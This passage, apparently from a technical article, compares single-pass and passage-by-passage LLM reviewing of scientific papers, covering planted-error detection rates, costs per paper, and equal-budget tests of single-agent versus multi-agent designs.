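The single pass matched none of Refine's comments. It commented on 12 of the 52 places that Refine had flagged, but the judge found that it raised a different issue each time. Its possible score was also limited because it wrote only about six comments per paper, while Refine wrote about 13. Even if each of its comments had matched a different Refine comment, the single pass could have reached only 44%, the share that the unmerged progressive list reached with 247 comments.

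More comments are clearly not the whole explanation, though, because the progressive method beat the local one with a third as many.

The larger problem is that the answer key consists of Refine's comments, so a system gets credit for repeating a bad one. Tan also describes Refine as the main inspiration for OpenAIReview and ran this comparison while developing the first version, so the passage-by-passage methods may have come to resemble Refine more than a plain prompt does. With only four papers, one additional match changes the score by almost two points. Tan advises readers to look at the example reviews themselves.

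The $4 for one progressive review would pay for about 13 single passes. At the same number of comments per pass, those would produce roughly 300 comments before removing duplicates, more than the progressive review produces before merging. Tan's table doesn't include results for repeated single passes.

### Planted errors and six models

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the answer-key problem by planting errors. Their main results cover 24 papers, three from each of eight subject areas ranging from pure mathematics to genomics. The table gives the share of planted errors each model caught in a single pass, in OpenAIReview, and in coarse, which assigns agents to sections. They didn't run coarse with the two most expensive models.

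| Model | Single pass | Passage by passage (OpenAIReview) | Section agents (coarse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 12.3% |

This comparison is the best direct evidence for reading a paper in pieces. Each row uses the same model for both methods, and the single pass received the whole paper. OpenAIReview scored higher with all six models, by 12 to 14 points for the two strongest and 14 to 25 points for the others.

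It also shows that dividing a paper can make a review worse. With all four models Nguyen and colleagues tried, coarse caught fewer errors than a single pass. They think this is because coarse selects five to ten priority comments instead of listing everything. That may be only part of the reason, because on the conference papers, coarse averaged about 18 comments when it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while a single pass by the same model produced fewer than five on the weaker half.

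#### How much less does each call read?

OpenAIReview's success doesn't necessarily show that models review short texts better. It reviews one passage at a time, but each call also includes the five preceding passages and the next two. A passage is up to about 8,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 tokens, so each call includes about 16,000 tokens in total. An average *Nature*-family paper is shorter than that.

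OpenAIReview would split the tomato paper into about 11 passages, and a reviewing call in the middle would include eight of them. Over all 11 reviewing calls, the model would read about 140,000 tokens of paper text, more than six times the length of the paper. It would also read each passage again to update the summary. OpenAIReview's method is therefore closer to reading most of the paper many times, focusing on a different passage each time, than to MARG's method of giving each worker 4,096 tokens.

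The kinds of error that GPT-5.5 caught fit this interpretation:

| Type of planted error | Single pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or interpretation | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small edit to an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Split reading hardly improved detection of changed signs in equations, which closer reading should catch if GPT-5.5 was overlooking details because there was too much text. Nguyen and colleagues credit the running summary for the larger gains on the other error types, since finding those errors often requires context from elsewhere in the paper. The longer list of comments could also explain much of those gains.

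The one reversal was in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 caught 79.3% of the errors (23 of 29) in a single pass and 62.1% (18 of 29) passage by passage. Those 29 errors came from only three papers. When the four cheaper models reviewed all nine mathematics papers in the full benchmark, they caught 45.8% of the errors passage by passage and 29.7% in a single pass. The reversal is probably due to chance or to something peculiar to GPT-5.5.

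#### What the test leaves out

The main results use OpenAIReview's comments from before the merging step. Merging shortened the lists by 20% to 30% for two of the cheaper models, and Tan's test shows that merging can remove real matches. If merging removed more than about one in six of the errors GPT-5.5 caught, OpenAIReview would no longer lead the single pass.

The number of planted errors also favours long reviews. Each altered copy contained perhaps 15 errors on average, so a reviewer that stopped after ten comments could not have caught them all. A comment also had to quote the altered text to get credit. Quoting the sentence in the abstract that the error contradicted would not count, and a model reading one passage at a time is less likely to quote from elsewhere.

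All the models ran with reasoning mode off. This probably hurt the single pass more, because OpenAIReview gives the model a fresh chance to work through each passage. In a single pass, a current model could normally reason before writing its review.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't count false comments. A complaint about a passage they hadn't altered could be wrong or could be about a real flaw in the original paper, and only an expert could tell which.

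Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments (38.5%) as false and another 49 as trivial. But only 2.5% of the comments received any vote, and users had no single-pass version for comparison.

The conference papers provide a more indirect check on whether OpenAIReview's extra comments are mostly noise. If they were, the number of comments should be a poorer guide to a paper's quality than it is in a single pass. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of papers, one well regarded and one not, and checked how often the weaker paper received more comments. With GPT-5.5, it did in 78% of pairs for the single pass and 83% for OpenAIReview. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 80% and 60%. Each method did better with three of the six models. The extra comments evidently include some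 real faults, but for some models they make the number of comments a worse guide to quality.

### What the extra reading costs

MARG read 167 times as many input tokens per paper as the truncating single pass and wrote 59 times as many output tokens. It also took about an hour longer than the other methods, though D'Arcy and colleagues estimate that running calls in parallel would make it two to ten times faster.

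The costs below are per paper. The first four rows use the MARG study's token counts and GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, with no discount for repeated text.

| System | Approximate cost per paper |
|---|---|
| Single pass on a truncated paper | $0.12 |
| Separate chunks, detailed prompt | $0.89 |
| Communicating agents, detailed prompt | $1.61 |
| MARG with specialised groups | $14.93 |
| AAAI-26 staged system | Under $1 |
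| OpenAIReview in Tan's test | $1 to $4 |
| Single pass in Tan's test | $0.30 |
| OpenAIReview in Nguyen and colleagues' test, first ten pages | $1.20 |
| Single pass in Nguyen and colleagues' test, first ten pages | $0.18 |

The last two figures come from total bills of $177 and $27 for 148 reviews each, divided equally between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAIReview cost six to seven times as much as the single pass.

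These costs matter little to an author with one paper, since almost anyone would pay $4, or even $15, to learn about the shared tomato plants before a referee did. They matter more to a conference. Reviewing all 22,977 of AAAI-26's papers at MARG's rate would cost about $343,000. The staged system that Biswas and colleagues built cost less than $23,000 even though it used the full paper at every stage, so a design can be affordable without splitting the text.

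Together AI argues that splitting can save money because small, cheap models can do most of the reading. The planted-error results give this some support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 55.8% of the errors when it read passage by passage, while in a single pass Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3% and GPT-5.5 caught 59.8%. In the test on conference papers, reviews by the four cheaper models cost an average of 11 cents across the three methods, so a split review by a small model may cost no more than a single pass by a large one.

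### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The tasks were factual questions that require several linked steps. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions for three of the five designs:

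- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.
- **Roles:** every agent gets the full question, but with a different job, such as solving it or looking for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
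| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design has room for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent is ahead on average, but the designs in which every agent sees the whole question nearly match it. The sequential design, which divides the question, stays about four points behind. Similarly, in reviewing, dividing the work by concern has generally looked safer than dividing it by text.

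Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full text, and M the messages agents write about the text.

1. The messages depend only on the text, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the text does: I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).
2. Suppose some rule gets the answer from the messages. A single agent with the full text could write the same messages and then apply the same rule.
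3. The lowest possible error rate with the full text is therefore no higher than with the messages: Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

The argument assumes that the single agent uses the text perfectly. A real model overlooks some of what it reads, so it works from a degraded version of C, which may be no better than good messages. If a model misses the sentence about the shared plants when it reads the full tomato paper, a worker's note about that sentence would be more useful to it than the paper.

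To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that a Qwen model received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led. At 70%, the sequential design was clearly better. When they instead left the text intact and added related but irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. A long paper is much more like the text with added sentences than the text with random tokens, because every sentence is readable but most are irrelevant to any particular fault.

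These results may still understate how well multi-agent reviewing works, because each question had only one correct answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as a sequence of agents, it considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as it did alone, and it often drifted away from the question. Drifting might help a reviewer who is looking for any of 20 possible faults. A review can also include the findings of both the single agent and the sequence. At least one of them was right on 461 of the 1,175 questions, compared with 389 for the single agent and 337 for the sequence.

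The limits also covered only thinking tokens, not input, so three agents that each read all 22,000 tokens of the tomato paper would count as using no more tokens than one. The designs did not have to use their full limits, and the single agent used fewer thinking tokens than the multi-agent designs, so the comparison, if anything, slightly favored the multi-agent designs.

The result of an equal-budget test also depends on which multi-agent systems it includes. *AgentBalance* (2025) describes a system that chooses its agents' models before deciding how the agents communicate. At the tightest token budget, this system scored 71.90 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while two other multi-agent systems scored just under 62.

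The obvious equal-budget control for split reviewing is to run the single pass several times and pool the comments. The nearest result is from Teo and colleagues' Multi-Layered Review, where pooling four reviews recovered about 18% of the contradictions that a single review had missed. OpenAIReview cost between six and seven times as much as a single pass and caught the equivalent of 29% of the errors that GPT-5.5 had missed.

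The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different, but they are close enough that repetition alone could account for much of OpenAIReview's lead. One way to measure how much of the lead remains would be to run GPT-5.5 six times on the same altered papers, use the same merging step for both systems, and have an expert count the false comments. At 18 cents a pass, the six runs would cost about $1.08 per paper, and the expert would cost far more.
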